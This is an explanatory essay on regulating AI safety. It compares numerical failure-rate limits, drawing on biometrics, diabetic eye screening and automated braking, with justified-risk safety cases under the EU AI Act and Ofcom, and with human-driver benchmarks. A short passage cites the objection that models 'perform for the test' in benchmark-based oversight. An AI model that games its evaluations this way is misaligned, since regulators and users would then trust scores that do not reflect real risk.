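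For some uses of AI, an acceptable failure rate will be hard to determine. Concorde's regulators could start from the accident record, but Levy and Perl concede that there is no such record or public consensus for AI in emergency response or acute triage, where people used to rely on instinct. They call for organised public deliberation on acceptable failure rates, which would have to create a consensus, but they don't specify how to run it.

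A stated number also lets outsiders test a company's safety claim and refute it if it is false. An inspector can confirm that a company has a risk-management plan, a safety officer and complete logs, but the company could have all three and still sell a product that fails one time in 20. If it claimed that the product fails no more than once in 1,000, anyone able to repeat the test could show that the claim was false.

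Piorkowski and colleagues add that standardised measurements let people compare systems, provided that a measure gives the same result whoever applies it and a better score reflects a real difference in risk. These conditions are hard to meet. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the format of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time. Unless the law also specifies how testers may format their requests, two honest auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

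Without a numerical limit, products with very different failure rates can pass the same assessment. For example, two companies might sell triage tools under a law that requires "reasonable" risk. Both might document their work, test on their own cases and have a physician sign the report, even though one tool misses one emergency in 200 and the other misses one in 20. Hospitals couldn't tell from the paperwork which tool was safer, and the company that spent more on safety would gain little from it. If the law allowed at most one missed emergency in 100, the company with the worse tool would have to improve it or keep it off the market.

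The limit on failures would also have to be binding. In Utah, physicians' advance checks on Doctronic's prescription tool end after 250 patients, but under a binding limit the checks would continue until the tool met it. Levy and Perl want developers to meet the limit before release because the usual alternative is to rely on users or human overseers to catch mistakes. They cite evidence that people overseeing fast automated systems catch only some errors and tend to defer to the system.

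### The two-stage proposal

Levy and Perl's proposal of April 2026 separates setting a limit on failures from measuring a system's failure rate. In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ (delta), and the operational domain, ε (epsilon). The domain is the range of variation, such as sensor noise or differences in phrasing, within which the system's response must stay the same. Regulators would define it with developers, based on the inputs the system is likely to receive in practice. The certification record includes the limit and the reasons for it, which the people affected can contest.

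In stage two, the developer runs the finished system on a sample of varied inputs and calculates an upper confidence bound on its failure rate. If the bound is no higher than δ, the system passes. If it is higher, the system fails, and the developer can look for the conditions that caused trouble, retrain the system and test it again. The test uses only what goes into the system and what comes out, including its confidence scores, so an outside body can repeat it without access to the network's internal values. (Whether such a test can establish a very low rate is a separate statistical problem.)

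Once the system is in use, a monitor would watch for conditions outside the domain. If a car met extreme weather that the test had not covered, for example, the monitor would trigger a fallback manoeuvre designed to minimise risk.

Levy and Perl designed the certificate to fit existing law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their risk management and accuracy but does not specify what form the evidence should take, and the certificate could serve as that evidence. Levy and Perl also suggest that courts might come to treat the certified rate as a benchmark, as they say already happens with accepted levels of risk in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

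The certificate covers less than the word "safe" implies, because it leaves out fairness, explainability, deliberate attacks and anything outside the domain. Levy and Perl acknowledge that if a regulator defines the domain badly, a system could pass and still be dangerous on the road.

### A risk budget for automatic braking

To show how the stages would work, Levy and Perl apply them to an emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They take aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours and treat it as a budget, which they divide among the conditions that can disturb the camera:

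P(total) ≈ Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here εᵢ is one kind of disturbance, P(failure | εᵢ) is the probability that the system fails when that disturbance is present, and ωᵢ is how often the system meets it. The regulator multiplies the two figures for each disturbance and adds up the results, and the total must not exceed δ. Levy and Perl name three disturbances: glare from the sun or headlights, physical damage to the lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. The noise is always there, so its weight is 1. They give no numbers for the others, but with invented figures the budget might look like this:

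| Disturbance | Share of driving hours | Failures allowed per billion hours with the disturbance | Failures used up per billion hours of all driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Glare | 10% | 3 | 0.3 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The budget allows a higher failure rate during rarer disturbances. That is reasonable for a fleet, but an owner who never replaces a scratched lens would always be driving with a failure rate about 20 times the overall limit. The sum also counts each disturbance separately, but low sun on a scratched lens may be far worse than either alone, so the regulator would have to give that combination its own entry in the budget.

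A bigger problem is that Levy and Perl directly compare a limit set per hour with a test result given as a probability per altered image. If every misread image counted as a failure, one failure per billion hours would be about 3 in 100 trillion images at the ten images a second in Lohn's example. The true conversion depends on how many misread images it takes to stop the car from braking.

The test also uses only images that the network already classifies correctly, and checks whether a disturbance makes it misclassify them. It therefore doesn't count pedestrians whom the network misses in perfect conditions. It also ignores needless braking, which can cause a rear-end crash, so a detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would pass easily.

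Levy and Perl's braking example is a worked proposal without measured results. They give no sample size or failure rate for any braking system, and they list certifying a real one among the priorities for future work. They also don't explain why a figure for aircraft should suit cars. The example is useful mainly for showing what a regulator would have to decide.

### Numerical limits for AI that already exist

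Regulators already apply numerical limits to some narrow AI systems. These are closer precedents than aviation, which gives software no failure rate, because the limits apply to the trained system's own answers. Each sets a figure for both kinds of error:

| Use | Wrong person accepted, or healthy patient flagged | Right person rejected, or disease missed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric login to US government systems | No more than 1 in 10,000 | Under 5% | First figure required, second recommended |
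| EU border, fingerprints against one record | 0.05% | Under 0.5% | Binding EU decision |
| EU border, face against one record | 0.05% | Under 1% | Binding EU decision |
| EU border, fingerprints against the whole database | 0.1% | Under 1.5% | Binding EU decision |
| EU border, face and fingerprints against the whole database | 0.1% | Under 1% | Binding EU decision |
| AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease | 17.5% | 15% | Goals for one product's trial |

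The login limits come from the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which require the limit on false matches to hold for every demographic group. NIST is less strict about rejecting the right person, who can usually try again or log in another way. The guidelines cover access to government systems, and NIST does not intend them to constrain standards elsewhere, so they are not a general law on face recognition.

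The maximum rate of one in 10,000 applies to each comparison, and an impostor may get several. NIST therefore also requires systems to switch off biometric login after 50 consecutive failures, or 100 if they can detect fakes. A stranger who used 50 attempts would get in about one time in 200 if the attempts were independent, but they would not be, because each uses the same face. The previous maximum rate was one in 1,000. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, NIST tightened it as the technology improved. This partly answers the worry that an official number will stay fixed at whatever was achievable when it was set.

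The EU's limits have firmer legal standing. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets maximum error rates for the Entry/Exit System, which records non-EU citizens who come for short stays. Operators can reduce one kind of error by moving the cut-off for a match, but this increases the other kind, so the decision fixes the rate of false matches and then caps the rate at which the system fails to recognise genuine travellers. However, it covers only this one system, run by public authorities, and not companies that sell face recognition to shops or employers. Its articles set no penalty for failing to meet the required rates.

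### The first autonomous diagnostic AI

The eye-disease figures come from the review of IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the manufacturer-funded trial behind the decision.

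The researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded those images without seeing the AI's results. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

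The goals were a **sensitivity** of 85% and a **specificity** of 82.5%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative. Of 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and 173 of them tested positive with IDx-DR. Of the other 621, 556 tested negative. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

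The trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial's formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. Forty patients also lacked an expert grade, and if the AI had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is above 75% but below 85%. A law requiring 85% sensitivity would have to specify whether a product must score 85% in a trial or prove that its true rate is at least that high, because the choice could decide whether the product reaches patients.

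These goals were not general law either. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), attributes them to "prespecified regulatory requirements" and to the number of patients the company expected to enrol. The company designed the trial with the FDA's input, which differs from the public deliberation that Levy and Perl want. The regulation that now covers such software, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, requires manufacturers to measure sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions and report confidence intervals, but it sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity.

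As a result, later products have had to meet different standards. According to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022), the rival product AEYE-DS had goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and scored about 93% and 91%. A newer version of IDx-DR had no fixed numerical target; Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) lists the acceptance criterion as substantial equivalence to the previous version.

AEYE-DS thus missed about 7% of diseased patients in its trial, and the original IDx-DR about 13%. The trials had different patients, so the real gap may be smaller, but both products are legal under the same rule. This is a milder, real example of the problem with the two triage companies. The level of a legal minimum also matters. Both products' trial scores would have met a minimum sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) of 85%, but IDx-DR would have failed at 90%. At the time, fewer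 than half of Americans with diabetes had eye examinations as often as recommended. Without IDx-DR, some of the patients whose disease it caught might have had no examination at all.

### What makes these limits workable

Each of these systems has a fixed task. A border system decides whether two samples come from the same person, and IDx-DR decides whether a patient has more than mild disease. The right answer does not depend on the system, and someone can find it at reasonable cost by checking a traveller's identity another way or paying experts to grade better images. Uses are also easy to count, since each comparison or patient is one case. A regulator can therefore calculate a failure rate without first deciding what the product is for.

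Pedestrian detection has these features too, although a regulator would have to choose the denominator carefully. In Utah, a regulator could set a limit on missed interactions between listed drugs, because a pharmacist can look up the right answer. Limiting "wrong" prescription renewals in general would be harder when physicians disagree about what a patient needs. Hiring is harder still, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. An employer who counts only bad hires misses the applicants who were rejected but would have done well.

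Most uses of general-purpose chatbots have none of these features. One conversation may contain a recipe, a legal question and a threat of suicide, and it isn't obvious whether to count that as one use or three. A regulator could set a limit for a narrow task, such as recognising the threat of suicide, but the limit would cover only that task. Levy and Perl report that their method's statistical assumptions often fail for language models when the input contains random typing errors. Where the method doesn't apply, they recommend closer human oversight and provisional safeguards for now.

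The precedents therefore support legal limits for recognition and screening, and probably for well-defined parts of larger systems. Someone other than the seller still has to be able to check the failure rates. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and security databases, regards independent evaluation as one of the best ways to ensure that biometric systems meet their requirements, but warns that Europe has limited capacity for it.

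### Test scores and harm

These figures all limit errors in a test or measurement, not the number of people harmed. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) object more generally that oversight based on benchmarks misses how models "perform for the test".

For biometric login, NIST accepts a much higher failure rate when an impostor actively tries to fool the system. Its limit of one in 10,000 assumes that the impostor simply presents their own face or finger. For impostors who use a photograph or a mask, NIST recommends only that tests show a success rate below 7%, which is up to 700 times as high. Active impersonation is one reason NIST doesn't let agencies rely on biometrics alone and also requires a physical item, such as a phone or security key.

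A regulator can narrow the gap by measuring failure rates in real use. The European Commission's decision requires checks at least monthly on data from border crossings. The system compares a traveller's sample with other people's records, so any match must be false. For searches of the whole database, it first searches without the traveller's own record, so any hit is an error, and then with the record included to see whether it finds the right person. Border staff don't have to judge each case, and the figures reflect the cameras and queues of a working border. However, the method would count an undetected impostor as a genuine traveller.

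The IDx-DR trial also took place in ordinary clinics, with new patients and locked software, so the company could not tune the product to the test. Abràmoff and colleagues report that an almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, compared with 87% in the clinics. They attribute the drop to a stricter standard of comparison, better images for the experts than for the AI, and a less selective choice of patients. A regulator who relied on the laboratory figure would have expected 3 missed cases in 100 instead of 13. A law that sets a number also needs to specify this kind of trial.

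The harm an error causes depends partly on how severe the missed disease is. Most of IDx-DR's misses were less serious than the headline figure might suggest, because it caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. A law could set a stricter limit for severe cases. Harm also depends on what happens after the error, such as whether a wrongly cleared patient comes back the following year. A manufacturer can't measure that before approval, and serious harm may be too rare for a trial of 900 people to detect.

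An AI regulator could derive a failure rate from a tolerable frequency of harm, as engineers do for a chemical plant, but it would need records of actual harm to check its estimates. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standardised and independently verified system to track such harms. Levy and Perl would let regulators revise a limit as conditions change, but they don't tie revisions to a count of injuries.

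## The case for requiring a justified judgement instead

A fixed limit can work where a regulator can define failure in advance and somebody can count it. Critics think too few uses of AI meet these conditions for a general law to depend on fixed limits. They would require the developer to explain, with evidence, why the remaining risk is acceptable, and let a regulator or an independent reviewer reject the explanation. The EU took roughly this approach in its AI Act, as did Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, when it decided against a numerical threshold for online age checks.

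### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or helps to run an electricity grid. Under Article 9, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to identify the risks, reduce them by design, and add safeguards or warnings for what is left. The residual risk, from each hazard and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". In most cases the provider makes that judgement and certifies its own compliance. (General-purpose models have separate duties and a code of practice, which also leaves developers to justify the risk they accept.)

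Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A company that sells software for sorting job applications must therefore state how accurate it is, but doesn't have to meet a numerical minimum. Outsiders can test the declared figure, but if they found 85% accuracy instead of a declared 95%, they could not show that 85% is too low.

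For some harms the Act covers, a numerical limit would be hard even to define. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann notes that providers must assess risks to privacy and equality as well as safety, and that the Act has no numerical thresholds for risks to privacy and equality. Teichmann would judge these risks by existing law instead. If a hiring tool's remaining bias amounts to systematic discrimination, the risk is unacceptable however accurate the tool is on average.

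Providers don't have to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force six days before that date (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own safety laws (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Machinery has left the full high-risk regime, but the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the amendment).

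The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish harmonised standards, which will set out how to comply. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding duties. The committee had not finished the standards when the EU postponed the duties, so it is not settled whether they will include maximum error rates. Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out measures and acceptable levels over time. A maximum error rate in a standard would be voluntary, but most companies would probably design to it, because otherwise they would have to prove compliance another way. A committee of engineers could then introduce numerical targets into European practice without a vote in any legislature.

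### When to stop reducing risk

The Commission's original 2021 draft required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this was unworkable because a developer can almost always add one more safeguard, and the rule sets no stopping point. The paper did not dispute that every residual risk should be acceptable, but objected that the draft offered no usable way to decide what is acceptable.

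The phrase "as far as possible" in the EU's draft AI law can be traced to EU law on medical devices, which defines it as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. The AI draft left that definition out. The European Commission had also read the phrase strictly before. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that let manufacturers of medical devices weigh the cost of a precaution, and the standards body later clarified that manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account in Europe. Organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer had done enough. Some consultants told their clients to keep the cost calculations in a separate document.

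Certifiers came to accept "state-of-the-art" precautions as proof that a manufacturer had reduced risk as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this close to circular, because the phrase seems to mean little more than good current practice in the industry. Smaller AI developers would probably look to the largest companies for that standard. Google had recently announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. If the leading companies determine how much risk is acceptable, commercial competition can raise that level.

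Fraser and Bello y Villarino proposed borrowing the reasonableness test from negligence law. A court applying it considers how likely and how severe the harm was, what a precaution would cost, and how much the precaution would reduce the activity's usefulness. Suppose the developer of a telephone triage tool could make it treat every borderline caller as an emergency. This would prevent two dangerous delays a year but send 5,000 more people to hospital unnecessarily. A strict reading of the Commission's draft would require the developer to make the change. Under a reasonableness test, the developer might make it only for borderline callers with chest pain, and would have to explain why that was enough.

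The test can also be stricter than the draft, because a system may have every safeguard anyone can think of and its risks may still outweigh its benefits. In that case, the developer should not release it.

Such weighing leaves a lot of room for disagreement, and companies have an interest in finding that precautions are expensive and risks small. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conceded that this objection was strong. They replied that "as far as possible" only appeared to avoid value judgements, and in practice left them to standards bodies made up mostly of industry insiders. They would instead tell companies to favour caution when uncertain, ideally through the British ALARP rule, which lets a company skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. They also wanted regulators and the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable.

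The EU adopted part of this. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had favoured the European Parliament's amendments over the Commission's draft, and the final Act falls between the two:

| | Commission's draft, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk must be | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduce risk by design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
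| Burden of the measures | No limit stated | "Appropriate and proportionate" | "An appropriate balance" |
| Experts and outside stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Involved when relevant, but only in the non-binding preamble |

The AI Act's rule on design, in Article 9, no longer uses the phrase "as far as possible". It requires what is technically feasible without mentioning cost, and a technically feasible safeguard can be ruinously expensive. Teichmann fills this gap by reading the whole Act as requiring risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This reading would make the Act much easier to apply, but no court has tested it yet. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", which remains in Article 15 for systems that keep learning after release, as another way of expressing ALARP. The Commission rejected the same reading of the phrase for medical devices.

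Teichmann's other main point is that the acceptable residual risk shrinks as methods improve. If an AI system that balances an electricity grid could cause an outage in very rare conditions, the provider has to ask whether anyone else has solved the problem. If someone has, the risk is no longer acceptable; otherwise, the provider can argue that it has done what current technology allows. That argument is persuasive only for small risks. If the whole industry were unable to prevent a common and deadly failure, that would be a reason to keep the systems off the grid.

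### How a safety case works

The words "acceptable" and "reasonable" don't specify what a company should write down. Engineers in other industries write a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators require one from nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms, and the UN rules on automated driving also rely on one.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool to sort arriving patients by urgency. The developer claims the tool is safe enough to order the queue at this hospital between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The argument has two steps. The tool seldom rates an emergency as non-urgent, and when it does, a nurse sees the patient within 30 minutes and corrects the mistake before the delay does harm. For the first step, the developer shows that the tool underrated 12 of 3,000 past emergencies. For the second, it provides the department's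 waiting times and the results of an exercise in which nurses assessed those 12 cases and recognised 11 as emergencies.

Then a reviewer who does not work for the developer challenges the case. The reviewer notices that the nurses in the exercise had not seen the tool's ratings, whereas nurses in the department would see them on screen and might simply accept them. The reviewer also finds that on winter weekends patients often wait 90 minutes for a nurse. The developer could respond by hiding each rating until the nurse has recorded their own, and by switching the tool off whenever the wait exceeds 30 minutes. It would have to test both changes and revise the case. If the developer had no good answer, the hospital would not use the tool.

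The tool's failure rate stays at 12 in 3,000, or 0.4%, throughout. A law that capped the measured rate of missed emergencies at 0.5% would have allowed the tool before anyone asked about the nurses. In a safety case, the developer still has to provide the 0.4% figure, but as evidence for one step of the argument, and has to explain why it is low enough given what happens next.

Defenders of safety cases think the approach suits new technology because a regulator doesn't have to know the hazards before anyone has built the system. The developer, who knows the design best, has to find them. One duty can cover both a hiring tool and a grid controller, even though they share no failure that a legislature could set a numerical limit for. A reviewer can raise a newly discovered hazard at once, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a limit. This advantage in speed is smaller where an agency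 can revise the number itself, as NIST did with its limit for biometric login.

### Why Ofcom declined to set a number

Ofcom's problem was narrower and seemed well suited to a numerical target. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from seeing it. One common method is facial age estimation, in which AI software estimates a person's age from a picture of their face. Everyone has a date of birth, so each estimate has a right answer, and each check counts as one use. The EU set binding error rates for border systems, which share these features.

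Ofcom's *Age Assurance and Children's Access* (2025) nevertheless concluded that numerical thresholds would not be appropriate "at this time". It instead set four criteria and left each service to assess whether its checks meet them. The first, technical accuracy, is how well a method performs in laboratory tests. Robustness is how well it works in unusual or real-world conditions, such as poor lighting or when a child holds up someone else's identity card. Reliability is whether the results are consistent and rest on trustworthy evidence, and fairness is whether the method works worse for some groups than for others.

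Ofcom wanted its guidance to be flexible, to favour no particular technology and to last, but it put off setting a numerical threshold because of the state of the evidence. It may introduce one after further developments in testing methods, industry standards and independent research on how well the checks perform. Ofcom's *Age checks to protect children online*, a shorter account of the decision, gives 99% accuracy as an example of such a threshold and says thresholds may one day complement the four criteria. Ofcom's decision therefore supports the view that a number can be set too early more than the view that numbers are wrong in principle.

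The regulator also declined to fix a "challenge age", the estimated age below which a user has to prove their age in some other way. It recommends that services using age estimation set one, but the right age depends on how accurate the software is. Yoti, a company that sells age checks, told Ofcom that a challenge age of 23 would let through fewer than 0.5% of 15- to 17-year-olds, and 25 fewer than 0.2%. Another respondent warned that a challenge age of 33 would put many adults through a second check. A legal challenge age of 25 might be needlessly strict for an accurate product and too lax for an inaccurate one. This is a good reason not to fix the challenge age, but it isn't a reason to reject a limit on the share of children who get through, because each company could choose whatever challenge age met that limit.

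Ofcom's approach is stricter than the words "highly effective" suggest. It rules out some methods, such as asking users to state their age. It also lists examples of likely breaches, including a face check that accepts a still photograph of an adult, and a service that encourages children to get round the check with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another country. Ofcom also tightened its draft guidance so that a service must show good test results, because the earlier wording might have let a service pass just for running a test.

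In 2026 the government asked Ofcom what "highly effective" should mean for a planned ban on social media for under-16s. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) identified four suitable methods: matching a photo ID, digital identity services, banking-based checks and facial age estimation. Jackson's *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* (2026) reported that Ofcom acknowledged children can find ways round any of them. VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) adds that Ofcom applied the same four criteria as before, and that about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence. A system that wrongly shut out all of them could still keep out 99% of younger children. To prevent this with numbers, a regulator would need a second limit, on wrongful refusals.

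### What goes wrong with judgement

A written argument can be bad and still look thorough. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. A contractor had completed a safety case for the Nimrod, and an outside adviser had approved it. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, treated the work as paperwork, and missed design faults they should have found. The inquiry still recommended keeping safety cases, in a shorter form that concentrates on the main risks. Defenders of safety cases usually reply that independent challenge will expose a weak argument, but this depends on the quality of the challenger, and AI providers that certify themselves under the EU's Act are not required to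 have an independent challenger.

Requiring a judgement also favours large companies. A number is the same for everyone, but a small developer has to pay someone to explain why its residual risk is acceptable, while a large one can employ a department to do it. Yoti complained that Ofcom's guidance had no definitive list of permitted methods, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom’s guidance on age checks for porn sites*. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, said in Biometric Update's *Highly effective age assurance poorly defined in Ofcom consult, says AVPA* that if Ofcom would not define "highly effective", the industry would have to do so through standards and certification. The companies that sell the checks would then decide how many children may get past them. The association has proposed a definition under which checks should keep out more than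 95% of under-18s and more than 99% of under-16s.

Defenders answer that standards and official guidance can spare small companies most of this work. The EU's experience gives them limited support. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blame late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities, for a burden on companies that was "heavier than expected". A law built on the word "acceptable" still needed someone to work out the details, and the details were not ready. (A law with numbers would have needed agreed test methods just as badly.)

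A standard based on judgement can also be harder to enforce. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks (Ofcom, 2026), which was an easy breach to prove. Later that month it began investigating whether Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, had met its duty to keep children away from pornography (Ofcom, 2026). If a service does have checks, Ofcom has to show that they are not effective enough, and the company can dispute each of the four criteria. Griffiths (2026), an Ofcom official, told the government in *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott* that clear law makes both compliance and enforcement easier, and asked for the social media rules to be as specific as possible. His main request was for clarity about which services the ban will cover, and he did not call for a numerical threshold.

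An AI law could address part of the problem by putting the burden of proof on developers, as British safety law puts it on employers. The regulator could then act against a company whose safety argument was poor, without first proving that the product was dangerous.

Research on older laws of this type is moderately encouraging. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examined rules on food safety, industrial accidents and pollution that require companies to plan how they will control risks but let them choose the methods. It concluded that such rules can work well when companies differ greatly and regulators have trouble measuring results, which fairly describes AI. It also warned that regulators have to be closely involved in how companies operate, and that people disagree about what counts as good management. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007)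 found that factories in American states that required them to plan reductions in toxic pollution cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere.

Bennear could make that comparison because American factories have to report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release each year. Nobody collects comparable figures for AI. Without some count of failures or injuries, a regulator could read many well-argued safety cases and still not know whether the systems they cover were getting safer.

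## The case for measuring AI against human performance

Governments count deaths and injuries on the roads, so they know roughly how safe human drivers are. A regulator can use those records to require that driverless cars be at least as safe as human drivers. A requirement set relative to how well people do the same task is called a **human benchmark**.

The argument for measuring AI against human performance is that society already tolerates the harm that human drivers and doctors cause. If a machine does the same work with less harm, using it is an improvement, even if it still hurts people. Suppose that human drivers have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and driverless cars would have 80. A regulator who kept the cars off the road until they could cut that to 10 would allow 20 avoidable crashes every time people drove that distance in the meantime. A human benchmark also gives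 the regulator a starting point, as existing accident rates did for Concorde.

But people accept the human failure rate only up to a point. The British government wants to cut road deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The EU aims to halve road deaths and serious injuries over the 2020s. If either plan worked, a benchmark fixed at today's rate would soon be too lenient.

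### Which human driver

Drivers as a whole include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Careful and competent drivers crash less often, and less often still in a new car that brakes by itself when a pedestrian steps out. A driverless car can beat one of these groups and lose to another. With invented figures, a car that has 5 serious crashes per 100 million kilometres would fare like this:

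| Human benchmark | Serious crashes per 100 million km | Result for a driverless car with 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 10 | Passes easily |
| Careful and competent drivers | 6 | Passes narrowly |
| Careful and competent drivers in new cars with automatic braking | 4 | Fails |

Whether the self-driving car reduces harm depends on what it replaces. Over a billion kilometres, it would have 50 serious crashes. Ordinary driving would have 100, so replacing it would prevent 50. If the car replaced careful chauffeurs in new cars, it would add 10. If its passengers would otherwise have taken the train or stayed at home, almost all 50 would be extra. A benchmark compares crash rates without accounting for what the car replaces, so a regulator could approve a car that meets it and still see injuries rise.

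### Europe's one death in 10 million hours

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) put a human benchmark into EU law for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk". This means more risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations, so a driverless taxi as dangerous as an ordinary taxi would meet the requirement.

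The manufacturer also defines the acceptance criteria, the level of safety its own tests must demonstrate. It must consider, where available, accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art in technology. These correspond roughly to the three rows of the table, and the rule doesn't specify which takes priority if they conflict.

A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours, as an indicative figure that a manufacturer "could" consider. A fleet of 10,000 taxis, each driving 10 hours a day, would log 36.5 million hours a year and, at that rate, kill three or four people. The figure is 100 times aviation's one in a billion, but it covers deaths from all causes together, whereas the aviation limit applies to each failure condition separately.

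Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) explain the footnote in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems*, a guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). They write that the figure comes from aggregated accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. It is therefore an estimate of how safe road transport is now, with both good and bad drivers included.

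An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), proposed a stricter indicative target of one hazardous error per billion hours. It derived this figure from "minimum endogenous mortality" rather than from human driving. That principle, used in railway engineering, starts with the death rate of the age group least likely to die of natural causes and lets a new technology add only a little to it. The usual allowance is one death per 100,000 people a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about one in a billion per hour. The draft also counted errors, many of which would kill nobody, so the final figure is probably more than 100 times as lenient.

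The voluntary JRC guide acknowledges that the footnote's figure, which covers the whole transport system, may not suit a particular vehicle. It therefore advises manufacturers to look for a comparable service: buses for a driverless shuttle, taxis for a robotaxi, trucks for freight between depots, and ordinary parking for a car that parks itself. It also allows denominators other than hours, such as kilometres or trips. The choice matters because vehicles travel at different speeds. In 10 million hours, a shuttle averaging 15 km/h covers 150 million kilometres and a truck averaging 80 km/h covers 800 million. The same hourly limit would therefore allow the shuttle more than five times as many deaths per kilometre as the truck.

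The averages also understate how well careful people drive. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that drivers in fatal crashes are not typical of competent and careful drivers. If drunk and reckless drivers did 10% of the driving and caused half the deaths, everyone else's death rate would be 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56% of the average. A driverless car that just met the footnote's figure would then kill people nearly twice as often as a careful driver. The guide suggests that manufacturers could make up for this by setting a more ambitious threshold, and that tightening it over time may be good practice.

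To compare a vehicle with the threshold, the manufacturer estimates the risk left over in all the situations that the specific tests don't cover. One method in the guide is to simulate many traffic scenarios and weight each by how often it happens. Another is to replay recordings of whole real journeys with the current software. A third breaks a failure into parts that can be tested separately, on the assumption that they go wrong independently. (No trial fleet drives far enough to confirm a death rate this low from deaths alone.)

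If good data on a comparable service don't exist, the manufacturer can propose criteria based on expert judgement instead of using poor data, or argue in some other way that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The approval authority then decides whether to accept the argument. In that case the human benchmark has little effect on the decision, and the manufacturer has to justify a judgement, as it would without a benchmark.

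### Who should set the level

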